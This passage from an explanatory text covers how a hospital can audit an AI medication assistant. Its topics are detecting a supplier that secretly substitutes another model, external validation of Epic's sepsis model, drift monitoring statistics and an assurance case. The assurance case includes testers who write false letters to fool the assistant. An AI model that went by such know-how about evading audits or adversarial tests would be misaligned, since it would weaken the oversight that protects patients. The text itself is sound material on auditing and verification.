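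*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that needs only the text of the answers from the provider. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so, and the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still highly surprising. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it usually detected a provider that substituted another model for 10% of answers. The chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings, and honest providers set off a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. But in one test setting, the method never detected an older model from the same family. It requires the advertised model's parameters, so it can't check closed models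 such as Gemini.

For a closed model, South and colleagues suggest random challenges, in which the hospital picks some past answers at random and asks the supplier to prove that the committed model produced them. If the supplier used another model for 10% of answers, 30 challenges would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The supplier only has to make 30 proofs, though even that may take too much computation for long answers from a large model. With attested hardware, each answer can come with its own signed record.

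### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Even an honest supplier that serves exactly the model it tested can be wrong about how accurate the model will be elsewhere. *External validation* tests a model on patients from places not involved in developing it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, had developed the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

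Wong and colleagues measured the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all stays.

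Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. But tuning the alarm threshold can't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. A different definition of sepsis could explain part of the gap. A hospital still needs a local test, because it can't assume that its definition matches the developer's.

### Drift and monitoring

A local test can also go out of date. In April 2020, the same Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis alarms because the arrival of Covid patients had led to too many false ones, even though the software hadn't changed. The medication assistant's accuracy could drift because of a redesigned allergy form, a new class of drugs, or a merger with a hospital whose nurses leave more fields blank.

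The best way to detect drift is to keep comparing a random sample of outputs with the truth. A pharmacist can check an allergy summary by interviewing the patient the same day. Other outputs can be checked only later or not at all. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant can't observe whether that person would have repaid the loan. Alarms can also change the outcome they predict. If a sepsis alarm leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alarm may look false.

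Small samples make monitoring unreliable. Suppose the hospital interviews 100 patients a month who report an allergy, and switches off the summaries if the error rate it finds exceeds the limit of 1 in 200. A single omission is then enough to switch them off. The table shows how often that would happen under this rule and under one that requires two omissions in the same month.

| True rate of omissions | Switched off after one | Switched off after two |
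|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 60% |

Under the stricter rule, an assistant twice as good as required would be switched off about one month in five. Waiting for two omissions avoids most of these false alarms, but then an assistant four times worse than allowed goes undetected in 40% of months. More interviews would reduce both kinds of error.

Between checks, software can track changes in figures that need no reference value, such as the share of blank allergy fields, the share of summaries with "no known allergies", or how often pharmacists overrule the assistant. If "no known allergies" rises from 85% of summaries to 93% overnight, somebody should investigate. But such a rise may have a harmless cause, and an attack on a single patient will hardly affect the totals. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz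 and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, treats the control of such changes as a separate risk area within reliability.

When monitoring finds a problem, the quickest remedy is often *rollback*, a return to the previous version of the model. This works if an update caused the errors, but if the allergy form has changed, the older model may misread it just as badly. To be able to roll back, the hospital needs a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the old version available. After a rollback, it still has to find and correct the false summaries already in patients' files.

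### The assurance case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine such evidence in an *assurance case*, a written argument that divides a claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The argument that the assistant's summaries meet the hospital's limits has at least seven steps.

| Link | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is right | Second interviews with patients | Patients forget an allergy both times |
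| The test measures accuracy | Enough cases, none of them seen before | Leaked questions or a bad scoring rule |
| The committed model got the score | Zero-knowledge proof or attestation | A flaw in the chip |
| The supplier serves that model | Random challenges | Proofs cost too much |
| The hospital's patients resemble those in the test | A local test | A new ward or form |
| The result still holds | Monthly interviews | Too few patients |
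| The limit for false letters holds | Testers who try to fool the assistant | An attacker finds a better letter |

An assurance case can create false confidence if the people writing it set out to confirm what they already believe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. He concluded that people had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this had undermined the work. The hospital should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the purchase to look for evidence against each link.

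The links also differ in how much strengthening them would add to overall confidence. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each of six links but only 60% confident that its patients resemble those in the test. If the links are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 44%. A flawless proof that the committed model got the score would raise overall confidence to 46%, while a local test that raised the 60% link to 80% would raise it to 59%.

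The link for false letters may be weaker still, because it has no equivalent of the 300 perfect trials. Even if skilled testers spend a month writing false letters and none fools the assistant, people must still use their judgement to estimate how well it would withstand someone with more time or a better idea.
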